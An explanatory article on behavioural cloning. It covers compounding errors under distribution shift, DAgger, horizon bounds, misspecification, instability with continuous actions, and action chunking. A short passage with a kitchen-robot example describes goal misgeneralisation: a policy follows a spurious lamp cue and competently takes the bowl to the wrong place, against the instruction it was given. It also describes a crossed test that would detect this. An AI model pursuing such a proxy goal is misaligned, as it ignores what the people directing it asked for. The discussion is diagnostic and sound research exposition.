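# Behavioural cloning under distribution shift, and why a task-conditioned policy can still pursue the wrong goal

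## What are behavioural cloning, distribution shift and a conditioned policy?

Behavioural cloning trains a machine to do a task by copying records of someone who does it well. While a person drives a car, flies a simulated aircraft or steers a robot arm by remote control, a computer logs the situation and the person's action at each moment. A learning algorithm then fits a function that predicts the action from the situation. Cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning that learns from examples of behaviour. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, improves behaviour by trial and error against a numerical reward. Cloning needs no reward, and it doesn't require the half-trained machine to practise. Such practice can be slow, costly and dangerous on a real robot.

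Problems arise when the machine meets situations that the records do not cover. For example, operators might steer a robot arm in a kitchen through two tasks, fifty times each: "put the bowl in the drawer" and "put the bowl on the stove". A lamp at the back of the counter, which nobody pays attention to, is on in forty-five of the drawer recordings but only five of the stove recordings, because the operators do most of the drawer runs in the evening. An arm trained on these hundred recordings can fumble the bowl, or it can handle the bowl perfectly and take it to the wrong place. These two kinds of failure need different explanations.

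### States, actions and the training objective

At each time step t, the world is in a state sₜ, which contains everything that affects what happens next, including the arm's pose, the bowl's position and weight, and whether the drawer is open. The arm receives an observation oₜ, here camera images and joint angles. Observations usually leave out part of the state, and here the cameras don't show the bowl's weight. The arm then takes an action aₜ, such as a small movement of the gripper, and the world moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

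A policy, written π, is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions, so π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps in the task. A demonstration is a trajectory produced by the expert. Strictly, a robot's policy depends on the observation o, not the state s. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) follows a common convention and writes s for the agent's input, but uses o when the sensors miss part of the state.

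Cloning pools the demonstrations into one large set D of state-action pairs and looks for the policy parameters θ (in a neural network, its weights) that

maximise Σ log π(a | s; θ), summed over all pairs (s, a) in D.

Training picks the parameters that make the expert's recorded choices as probable as possible. The logarithm makes the penalty large for confident mistakes. If the policy gave probability 0.9 to what the expert did, the penalty for that pair is about 0.1, but if it gave probability 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. With enough data and a flexible enough policy, the best solution reproduces the expert's frequencies. For example, if operators gripped the bowl by its near rim in seven out of ten recordings of the same state, the trained policy does so with probability 0.7.

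For continuous quantities such as movements, many systems use a simpler loss, the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action. This is the same objective under the assumption that the expert's actions scatter around a single value in a bell curve of fixed width, which is often false. If half the operators grip the left rim and half the right, the prediction with the smallest squared error lies in the middle, where there is nothing to grip. Stanford's 2025 lecture slides *Imitation Learning* describe this averaging as a constant problem in practice, especially when several people have supplied the data. Many current robot policies avoid it by starting from random noise and refining it into an action in small steps, which can represent several distinct good actions at once.

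Nothing in the objective refers to where the bowl ends up. Training compares actions with actions, one moment at a time.

### From ALVINN to robots that take instructions

Histories of behavioural cloning usually begin with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau reported in *ALVINN* (1988) that it could follow a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. This first version learned from 1,200 artificial road images rather than from a human driver. Each image was paired with the curve that would bring the van back to the middle of the road. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau described a later version that learned to predict a person's steering from the camera image while the person drove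 for about five minutes. The network could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data.

The name "behavioural cloning" took hold at about the same time in separate work on control rules that people could read. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a 1992 experiment in which three people each flew thirty flights in a simulator, producing logs of about 90,000 events. A decision-tree program turned each pilot's logs into if-then rules for the controls, with separate rules for each of seven stages from take-off to landing. The resulting autopilots flew very smoothly because the program had pruned away many of the pilots' slips and corrections, but they could fail entirely in situations outside the recorded experience.

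Today's robot policies use the same method at a much larger scale. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) traces their development through RT-1, which learned to follow instructions from a large body of robot demonstrations, and RT-2, which started from a model already trained on images and text from the web. Systems like RT-2 are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs. These are robot policies, usually built on a pretrained vision-language model, that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. A recent one is π0.7, a model with about five billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, train it to maximise the (approximate) log-probability of recorded actions, which is the cloning objective, but their data include failed attempts and runs that earlier models carried out on their own, as well as expert demonstrations. *CogACT2*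 (2026) adds a different kind of data by converting still photographs into movement targets for objects and viewpoints that no robot recording contains.

Supervised fine-tuning trains language models by behavioural cloning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the prompt and the answer so far. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the length of the answer is the horizon. The Stanford slides compare next-word prediction to robot control because in both cases a network learns a probability distribution over what comes next.

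### Why cloning is not ordinary supervised learning

Cloning trains a policy on pairs of inputs and correct answers, the same kind of data used to train a program that labels photographs. But a policy's mistakes change its later inputs, while a labelling program's mistakes do not. If a policy steers a car too far left, the next camera image shows the road from too far left.

The probability of a whole trajectory makes the difference exact:

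p(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · … and so on to step T.

The policy π is the expert's during data collection and the clone's after training. These two policies differ slightly, so the clone visits a different mix of states from the one it trained on, even if the starting states p(s₁) and the world's dynamics P stay the same. This is policy-induced shift, a distribution shift that occurs because the policy's own mistakes lead it to states the expert never visited. Its actions are less reliable in those states, so small errors can compound over the rest of the task.

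Pomerleau saw in 1991 that recordings of a competent driver, who keeps the van in the middle of the road, contain no examples of returning there from the edge. He created the missing examples with software that shifted every camera image sideways to make fourteen more, as if the van had strayed by various amounts, and corrected the steering direction for each.

Developers can easily check a clone by holding back some demonstrations and measuring how well it predicts the expert's actions in them, but that test covers only states the expert reached. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) cites the robomimic study, which compared six learning algorithms on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks and found that a low error on held-out data did not guarantee success at the task. Developers therefore have to run the arm to find out whether it can move the bowl.

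Environment shift enters the formula through p(s₁) or P, because the world itself has changed. Someone may have moved the drawer, swapped the bowl for a heavier one or put the arm in another kitchen. Under environment shift, even an expert who took over the controls and started the task afresh would meet unfamiliar states, whereas under pure policy-induced shift the expert would meet only familiar ones. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), who use the term for changed dynamics in *Learning When to Stop*, give the example of a car that has learned only on dry, sunny roads and then meets a blizzard. They point out that if the states an expert would visit in the new environment do not overlap with those in the old one, even unlimited demonstrations from the old one cannot determine the right actions. They propose a policy that can stop when its training no longer supports a choice.

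Even a small change in the environment can make a cloned policy fail. In an experiment in *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), a robot had to pick up a red block and place it in a bowl. A cloned policy that was almost perfect in its training environments did much worse when the colours of the table and the bowl changed. The network that located the block was unaffected because the block was still red.

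The two kinds of shift often occur together. For example, a heavier bowl is a change in the world. It sags in the gripper, and the arm responds clumsily and moves into a posture that no operator produced.

Much of the literature blurs the distinction by using "covariate shift" for both. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists covariate shift among the main obstacles to relying on cloned policies. Santana uses the term for the drift that follows from the clone's own errors, while *Deceptive Risk Minimization* uses it for the change of table and bowl. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) uses it for a third case, in which every recorded action is what the expert would do, but the recordings contain some states far more or less often than the expert would meet them. A claim to have solved covariate shift therefore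 means little unless the reader knows which of these is meant.

### Telling the policy which task to do

Even in states the expert visited, the right action can be ambiguous. ALVINN had trouble at forks in the road, where it might favour both branches at once and swing between them. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, explain that more data of the same kind would not help, because a driver's choice at a junction depends on the destination, which the camera image does not show. The kitchen arm has the same problem when it is holding the bowl, the drawer is open and the stove is clear. Without the instruction, the operators' recordings give conflicting examples of where to go next.

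The remedy of Codevilla and colleagues was to record the driver's intention as well and to supply it as a further input. The result is a conditioned policy, π(a | s, z), which receives a task input z as well as the observation. Training hardly changes:

maximise Σ log π(a | s, z; θ), summed over all triples (s, z, a) in D.

Task inputs come in several forms:

- A label from a fixed list. Codevilla and colleagues used driving commands such as "turn right at the next intersection", each coded as one item in a short menu.
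- An instruction in ordinary language, the usual choice for VLAs. *APT* (2026) writes the policy as π(a | v, ℓ), with v for the visual observations and ℓ for the language.
- A goal image, which shows how the scene should look afterwards. Ai and colleagues add pictures of the near future because words such as "open the fridge door" leave out how to grasp the handle.
- A target return, meaning the total reward that the run should collect. Gao and colleagues describe Decision Transformer, a model that predicts actions from a desired return together with past states and actions.

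Some systems also condition the policy on how the task is done. The inputs to π0.7 can include a run's speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a marker for mistakes. With these labels, the model can train on poor runs without treating them as good examples, and an operator can request a fast, high-quality run when the model is in use.

A task input makes the intended task available to the policy, but the policy may not use it. Codevilla and colleagues warned that a network that receives the command as one input among others "is not forced" to take it into account.

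### A dropped bowl and a misplaced one

When we attribute a goal to a policy from its behaviour, we claim that some outcome, such as the bowl being in the drawer, predicts what the policy does across a range of situations, including ones where it has to reach that outcome by a different route. This claim describes a pattern in the policy's actions and does not specify what produces them. Bain and Sammut stress that their flight clones had "no representation of goals", but "it is trying to land" would have been a fair description of a working clone's behaviour in the last stage of the flight.

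Suppose the kitchen arm now has a conditioned policy, and someone tells it to "put the bowl on the stove". The gripper closes a centimetre too high and the bowl tilts. No operator ever let the bowl tilt, so the recordings don't show what to do next. The arm jerks upwards and drops the bowl on the floor. This is incompetence, because no plausible goal would explain the movements, and the same thing could have happened if the arm had been moving the bowl to the drawer.

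On another evening the instruction is the same, but the lamp is on. The arm grips the bowl, carries it past the stove and puts it in the drawer, moving as skilfully as the operators did but to the wrong destination. A policy that chose its destination by the lamp alone would have agreed with the operators in ninety of the hundred demonstrations, so the training data provided only modest evidence against it. This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy that behaved as intended in training competently pursues an unintended goal in a new environment.

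One misplaced bowl is weak evidence for that diagnosis, since the arm might have gone to the drawer by chance. A crossed test gives better evidence by pairing a task input with a scene cue that accompanied a different task in training. Here, that means giving the stove instruction with the lamp on and the drawer instruction with the lamp off, many times each. If the bowl goes to the drawer whenever the lamp is on and to the stove whenever it is off, the lamp rather than the instruction determines the destination.

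## Why do small imitation errors grow when the policy acts on its own?

The kitchen arm's first slip was small, and it dropped the bowl mainly because of how it responded when the bowl tilted. A photo-labelling program with a 1% error rate gets about one label in a hundred wrong. A policy that acts on its own with the same error rate can get one step in a hundred wrong, or several dozen. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives an upper bound on how much these errors can grow, and much of the later theory of cloning either improves on that bound or explains when it applies.

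### The quadratic bound

Suppose that each step of a task has a cost between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (as bad as possible), and write J(π) for the total cost that a policy π incurs on average over T steps. Let ε be the clone's error rate, the probability that it picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Developers can estimate ε from held-out demonstrations. The bound is

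J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done. It has therefore met only states that the expert would have met, and its chance of slipping is the one the developers measured. If εₜ is the error rate at step t, the chance that the first mistake falls on step t is at most εₜ. After that mistake the clone may be in states that no recording covers, so the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 on step t and on every later step. Adding up all the steps on which the first mistake could fall gives

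extra cost ≤ ε₁·T + ε₂·(T − 1) + … ≤ T·(ε₁ + ε₂ + …) = T·Tε.

One factor of T counts the opportunities for a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that the mistake can spoil.

For a clone with ε = 0.01 on a task of T = 100 steps, T²ε is 100, the whole task, so the bound rules nothing out, but the expected loss can be calculated directly. If one mistake ruins every later step, step t goes well only if the clone has made no mistake so far, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. Summing 1 − 0.99ᵗ over the hundred steps gives about 37 lost steps on average. If the clone can undo each mistake at once, it loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 step on average. The two clones would get the same score on held-out demonstrations, and their losses differ only because of whether the task lets them recover from a mistake.

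The quadratic growth shows most clearly on short tasks. At the same error rate, if a mistake ruins every step after it, the clone loses about 0.5 steps of a 10-step task and about 2 steps of a 20-step task, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss. On long tasks the loss grows more slowly than quadratically, because further mistakes add no loss once a run is ruined.

No better bound is possible without further assumptions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. It errs with probability ε when it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous prediction. The expected number of mistakes is then

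T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2,

which comes to about 29 for the same ε and T. The formula describes a predictor that each slip flips from right to wrong, or back again. Some slips therefore repair earlier ones, and the loss still grows with T²ε as long as ε is small.

A cloned controller could also fail for more ordinary reasons. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, checks these for a racing game in which the controller soon drives off the road. A linear rule could predict the human's steering well, so the controller was not too simple. Its errors on held-out data were close to its training errors, so it had not merely memorised its training data. Using a very large set of recordings didn't help either. This left policy-induced shift as the explanation. Bagnell also suggests reading T as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can go on causing others, which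 may be much shorter than the task.

### Asking the expert about the clone's own states

In that game, Super Tux Kart, the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. Ross and colleagues found that adding more laps of human driving to the training data didn't reduce the number of falls per lap. The laps were very similar, and none showed how to get back from the edge.

Their remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects data in the states that the clone itself reaches:

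1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. They run this policy and record the states it visits, including those its own mistakes lead to.
3. For each recorded state, the expert supplies the action they would have taken. These corrections enter the dataset but don't alter the run, since the policy is in control.
4. The developers add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, train a new policy on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

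After several rounds, researchers keep the policy that does best in validation. They can also let the expert make some of the decisions in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states a better one would never reach.

In the racing game, each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 15 rounds, Ross and colleagues had a policy that never fell off the track, whereas Bagnell puts ordinary cloning at three to four falls per lap. Their Super Mario Bros. experiment showed the missing data more clearly. The expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The clone would run up against an obstacle and stay there because it had no example of what to do from that position. DAgger's later rounds supplied such examples, and Mario then covered about 3,000 units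 on stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300.

The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the program read a word letter by letter and used its previous guess to help predict the next letter. DAgger raised the share of correct letters from 83.6% to 85.5%. The previous guess was only a small part of the input compared with the image of the letter, so a wrong guess had a limited effect on the next prediction.

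Training on the clone's own states gives a low error rate where it counts, but the cost of each remaining error still depends on the task. Ross and colleagues capture this with a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy with error rate ε on its *own* states then satisfies

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

To see why, suppose the clone controls the first k steps of a run and the expert controls the rest. Increasing k from 0 to T, one step at a time, hands the whole run from the expert to the clone. Each increase makes a difference only if the clone picks a wrong action at the added step, and the difference is then at most u. The clone's error rate averages ε over the T steps, so the expected total difference is at most uTε.

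A task is recoverable if u stays small as T grows. In the example with 100 steps, u is 1 when the clone can undo a mistake at once, but close to 100 when an early mistake ruins all the remaining steps. DAgger can therefore teach the kitchen arm to straighten a tilting bowl. It offers no guarantee once the bowl has smashed, because even an expert who took over then couldn't save the task. When u is as large as T, the bound is quadratic in T again.

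The theorem guarantees that at least one round produces a good policy, though not necessarily the last, and the number of rounds required grows roughly in proportion to uT. The policy class must also contain a policy that predicts the expert's actions well on all the states collected. According to Bagnell, either this prediction problem becomes too hard to solve, or DAgger finds a policy with an error of about Tε over the whole task.

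Keeping an expert available to label the states the policy reaches is also a practical burden. Robot developers often choose an easier measure and have the policy carry out several movements per observation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual argument for this, that it reduces the number of decisions. A run of 100 steps in blocks of ten contains ten decisions, so one bad decision has fewer chances to lead to another.

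### Why the quadratic gap is not inherent

These results made interactive training look fundamentally better than cloning from a fixed set of recordings. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the apparent gap came from the analysis. It examined how well a clone performs after training on n complete demonstrations, rather than how much a given ε can lower its performance.

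The older analysis bounds the clone's loss by multiplying two bounds. If the developers choose from a class Π of |Π| possible policies, n demonstrations reduce the per-step error rate ε to roughly log|Π|/n, and multiplying by T² for a run of T steps gives a loss of about T² log|Π|/n. Each bound is tight for some task, but the two worst cases can't occur together. Let ρ be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert *anywhere* in a run. A run can lose at most T, so the clone loses at most Tρ on average. If its mistakes cluster so that nearly every step of a bad run is wrong, ε is about as large as ρ, and T²ε is about T times larger than Tρ. If each bad run contains a single mistake, ε is only ρ/T, and T²ε equals Tρ.

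Training with the log loss, the cloning objective given earlier, keeps ρ small directly. The probability of a trajectory depends on both the policy and the world's dynamics P, but P doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. Maximising the sum of log π over single steps therefore maximises the probability of the whole recorded trajectories. Standard results on maximum likelihood then bound the distance between the clone's and the expert's distributions over trajectories, and T does not appear in that bound. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, Foster and colleagues prove that ρ is at most four times this distance.

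They also use a symmetry. The value of ρ is the same whether the expert or the clone is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. The older proof picked up its additional factor of T in passing from the expert's states to the clone's, and here that passage costs nothing. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(clone) falls short of J(expert) by at most 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

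where J now stands for average total reward and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. For a class of a million policies and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 140R/n. So 2,800 demonstrations would guarantee a shortfall of no more than 5% of R, whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000. A real network can represent vastly more policies than that, so the example illustrates how the bound behaves and should not be used to plan data collection.

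How the shortfall grows with the horizon, for a fixed number of demonstrations, depends on how reward accumulates and on whether one set of parameters serves every step:

| | Parameters shared across steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward fixed in range | No growth | Grows with T |
| Up to 1 unit of reward per step | Grows with T | Grows with T² |

The left-hand column describes nearly all modern systems, since a robot's network or a language model uses the same weights at every step. Sharing parameters keeps log|Π| from growing with the horizon, as long as longer tasks don't need a more complicated policy. Foster and colleagues prove that, with shared parameters, no interactive method can improve on the linear rate across all tasks, even if every mistake is easy to repair. When each step has a separate policy, DAgger keeps a provable advantage on recoverable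 tasks.

The result depends on several other assumptions, including that the expert is deterministic. If the expert's actions vary, as they do when operators grip a bowl by either side of its rim, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed then grows with T² when every step earns reward, even with interactive training.

The choice of loss also matters. A loss that counts mistakes achieves the same rate if training finds a deterministic policy that makes no mistakes on the recordings. But if training stops slightly short of that, the remaining error can hurt performance T times as much, whereas under the log loss its effect doesn't grow with T. Finally, the policy class must contain the expert, an assumption called realisability.

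Interaction can still be better for particular tasks. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated pattern, but the second step can correct any deviation from it. A clone has to learn the whole pattern from recordings, whereas DAgger can learn just the correction, which takes far fewer runs.

Their experiments kept to the theorem's assumptions. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure that must walk to the right, they trained an expert network by reinforcement learning and made it deterministic. They gave the clone the same architecture with fresh random weights, so a perfect copy was certainly possible. With total reward normalised, the gap between the clone's reward and the expert's hardly changed as they raised the horizon from 50 steps to 500. In the Atari game Beamrider the gap fell slightly, possibly, they suggest, because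 longer recordings contain more state-action pairs.

In the text generation experiment, a small transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) learned from another to complete strings of brackets so that each bracket closed in the right order. Its shortfall did increase with length. Longer strings need a more complex policy, so log|Π| can't stay fixed, and the growth in the expert networks' weights fits this explanation. The effect was milder in a simple driving game.

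In the Walker2d runs, a policy's held-out loss tracked its reward closely during training under the log loss. Under squared error, policies with almost equal held-out losses could earn quite different rewards. The earlier finding that a low held-out error doesn't guarantee success may therefore be partly due to the choice of loss, at least where the clone can copy the expert exactly.

### When no available policy matches the expert

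Realisability rarely holds outside such experiments, and Bagnell called it "generally far too strict" in 2015. For example, a human operator feels the bowl slip, but the arm's cameras don't record the feeling. A small language model trained on a large one's answers may lack the capacity to reproduce them. When no policy in the class matches the expert, theorists call the problem misspecification. More demonstrations reduce sampling error, which comes from seeing a limited number of runs, but they can't add a matching policy to the class.

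*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, October 2025) reports evidence that errors grow with the horizon more because of misspecification than because of sampling error. The experts controlled a simulated walker, dog and humanoid with full access to the simulator's internal state, but the clones received only the last three frames of observations, so they generally could not copy the experts exactly. The experimenters varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and adjusted the scores for run length and average prediction error, so that any remaining growth would indicate compounding. The adjusted scores depended strongly on the horizon for cloning and more weakly for DAgger, probably because DAgger learns to recover.

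The contrast with the flat Walker2d results is suggestive, but the two papers differ in more than misspecification. Song and colleagues trained their clones with squared error and used some harder bodies. The choice of loss probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Foster and colleagues found that squared error and log loss performed about equally well on Walker2d. A cleaner test would use one task and one body and vary only what the clone can observe.

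Song and colleagues also show in theory how misspecification can build up. Suppose that each observation is misleading with probability δ. If the world is predictable, earlier observations help clarify the current one, and a clone that remembers them all falls short of the expert by only order δ over the whole task. If the world changes completely at random at every step, earlier observations don't help, so the clone risks a new misreading each time. The gap from the expert then grows with δT until it reaches its maximum, however long the clone's memory.

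The expert's behaviour also matters. In a humanoid task with noisy motors, clones earned more reward when their expert had been trained with more noise than the task had, rather than the same amount. Experts trained with more noise chose actions that were easier to predict from incomplete observations.

Ordinary cloning can choose a poor policy when the policy class contains a very good copy of the expert but no perfect one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that over a run of T steps, minimising log loss can select a policy whose squared distance from the expert is about T times that of the very good copy. For example, suppose one policy matches the expert everywhere except that it gives zero probability to an action the expert takes once in ten thousand runs. As soon as that action appears in the data,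 the policy's log loss becomes infinite and training rejects it. A policy that is slightly wrong at every step has a finite loss, so training selects it instead, although its errors accumulate over the run.

The part of the reward shortfall caused by misspecification, where the policy class doesn't contain the expert, can grow with the square root of the number of steps, T. Ignoring constants, if the best policy in the class is within 1% of the expert, cloning on a 100-step task might produce one that is off by about 10%.

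Rohatgi and colleagues show that a different training method could in principle avoid this, since the recordings contain enough information to find a policy almost as good as the best in the class, with no penalty for length. Their method compares candidate policies on whole trajectories, which is impractical for large classes. Any method that adds up separate losses for each step, as cloning and next-token prediction do, cannot avoid a factor of T in the worst case. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, they also prove that no efficient algorithm can do dramatically better for a simplified family of language models. However, the worst case that produces the factor of T is somewhat artificial, because the best available policy is already exponentially close to the expert.

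These results also apply to language models, and they suggest a practical improvement for training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Mixing the larger model's probability for each token into the smaller model's loss prevents the infinite penalties.

Many robot policies choose each movement from a fixed set, so they must round the expert's actions to fit. This rounding can cause misspecification, and the error would remain even with perfect knowledge of the expert. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that the rounding error adds to the sampling error and that, in the worst case, the sum is multiplied by the horizon.

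Practising in the environment can limit the growth of such errors, but *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) stresses that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove the misspecification itself. In its method, the learner practises from starting points sampled from the expert's runs, and the guarantee requires a further condition on the policy class. Learning from recordings alone is more limited. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes a result that, when the policy class does not contain the expert, any guarantee for imitation from recordings alone must include a term for how well the recordings cover the relevant states.

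### The same environment throughout

The bounds for cloning and DAgger compare the clone with the expert in one environment, with the same starting states p(s₁) and dynamics P as the training runs. DAgger widens the range of states in the data, but the additional states come from the same kitchen, with the drawer in the same place. Cohen (2021) pointed out that the existing formal guarantees also required the environment to restart between runs, so that a mistake in one run couldn't affect the next. For an environment that never resets, Cohen proposed an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for help.

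A low error rate in one environment does not guarantee a low error rate after the environment changes. Goel and colleagues account for this in their definition of misspecification. They calculate the probability that a policy departs from the expert at some point in a run, separately for the training and test environments, and use the larger value.

Suppose the kitchen lamp had been on in all fifty drawer recordings and off in all fifty stove recordings. As long as that pattern held, an arm that ignored its instructions and followed the lamp would always act as the operators did. Its ρ would be zero, and under the bounds it would count as a perfect clone. But the bounds would not apply if someone turned on the lamp and asked for the bowl to go on the stove.

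## Why can errors grow faster still when actions are continuous?

The log-loss guarantee works by keeping ρ small, where ρ is the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert anywhere in a run. This makes sense when a policy picks from a list, such as a language model's tokens or the buttons on a game controller, because a good clone usually makes exactly the expert's choice. But a robot arm's actions are real numbers. If the operator would move the gripper 2 centimetres and the clone moves it 2.001, that counts as a disagreement, and tiny differences like this occur at almost every step. ρ is therefore about 1 for excellent and hopeless clones alike, so the bound doesn't limit how badly either could perform.

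*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of a learner that sees n exact values of an unknown function whose slope never exceeds 1. The learner can reduce its error to about 1/n, but in the worst case the probability that its prediction is exactly right stays at zero. Rounding actions to a fixed set of values, as in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, makes exact matches possible again, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can grow exponentially with the horizon.

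With continuous actions, it matters most whether the environment amplifies or shrinks a small error. Suppose a slip puts the gripper 0.001 centimetres off course and the deviation grows by 10% a step. After 100 steps it is 0.001 × 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14 centimetres. If the deviation instead shrinks by 10% a step, the total never exceeds 0.01 centimetres, even with a new slip of 0.001 centimetres at every step.

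### Exponential growth in a stable system

Control engineers call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning can be unsafe even in a stable system. The systems in their main theorem are stable both when left alone and when the expert controls them. The expert is deterministic, and its action changes smoothly with the state. The learner is given n demonstrations but not the system's dynamics.

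For these tasks, a learner can reduce its error on the expert's own states to some small εₙ. But if it returns a simple policy, then on at least one of the tasks its error in use is at least a constant times

min(1.05ᵀ · εₙ, a cap that depends on how smooth the policy must be).

The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. A policy counts as simple here if it is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has the same random noise (if any) in every state. The same limit applies to any training method, including reinforcement learning from the same recordings, even if the learner is given the cost function it should minimise.

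The proof uses two candidate systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The relevant demonstrations vary along only one direction of the state space, and in that direction the two systems and their experts behave identically, so the learner can't identify its system from the demonstrations. A small error then pushes the learner off in a second direction, which the demonstrations don't cover.

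Doing nothing would be stable in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert. Copying the expert along the recorded direction has a side effect, because in the first system it cancels an interaction between the two directions that had kept the system stable. With one choice of numbers that the construction allows, each step multiplies a deviation in the second direction by

1.4 + a in the first system, or −0.9 + a in the second,

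where a is the strength of the clone's own response to the deviation. The deviation shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. That requires an a between −2.4 and −0.4 in the first system and between −0.1 and 1.9 in the second, and no number is in both ranges. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the deviation grow by 15% a step whichever system the clone is in. If the learner knew the dynamics, it could simply pick a response that works.

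When the system is unstable without a controller, the factor rises to 2ᵀ, again up to a cap. This holds for every policy, however complicated, provided the state has enough dimensions.

Better data can prevent the problem. If the expert's states are spread smoothly in all directions around its usual path, the recordings also cover the second direction. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when a smooth policy is trained on such data by ordinary cloning, its error in use grows only in proportion to T, apart from a small term for states near the edge of the spread.

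More complex policies can also avoid the bound for stable systems, at least in the paper's examples. In a one-dimensional version where the learner doesn't know the sign of the system's response, the policy can alternate between the corrections for the two signs. The wrong correction enlarges the deviation, but the right one removes it completely, leaving nothing for later corrections to enlarge. Choosing between the two at random works less well but still limits the expected damage.

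In simulations of the difficult stable system, a plain clone's error when controlling it rose during training, even as its loss on held-out demonstrations fell. A diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action, did better, and executing its actions in blocks of four or eight helped further. Random commands did better than every learned policy, because the system settles on its own unless something keeps disturbing it in the wrong way.

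### Chunks and deliberate disturbances

In action chunking, a policy executes several actions for each observation. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) distinguishes the prediction horizon, the number of actions predicted, from the execution horizon, the number executed before the next prediction. A short execution horizon lets the robot respond sooner, but it requires more computation and creates more joins between separately generated chunks.

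*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains how chunking can prevent exponential growth. In the two-system example, the deviation grew because the clone kept responding to it. The clone can't respond during a chunk, so in a stable system the deviation has time to shrink before the next observation. With long enough chunks, the clone's error in use is at most a constant times its error on the expert's states, regardless of the horizon. The chunks don't have to be very long, but the robot has to execute them, and predicting ten actions but carrying out only the first doesn't give the same guarantee.

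The theorem requires a system that is stable without feedback from the policy. Robot arms often nearly meet this requirement, because the policy only sets target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. On Tool Hang, a difficult simulated assembly task, Zhang and colleagues found that executing somewhat longer chunks sharply raised the success rate. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

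For unstable systems, they change the data instead. While the expert performs the task, software adds small random disturbances to the commands, but the dataset records the action the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert recovers. Unlike DAgger, this method collects all its data in a single round. The disturbances enter through the same motors as the clone's mistakes would, so they push the system furthest in the directions where mistakes grow fastest, and the data covers those directions most.

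If the expert and the dynamics are smooth, a policy trained on an equal mixture of disturbed and ordinary demonstrations has an error in use that grows at most in proportion to T. The ordinary demonstrations are necessary because disturbances can shift the average path away from the expert's usual one. On HalfCheetah, the method performed about as well as DAgger. Recording the disturbed commands instead of the intended ones failed badly at high noise levels. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that disturbing a robot's movements during delicate work may be a bad idea.

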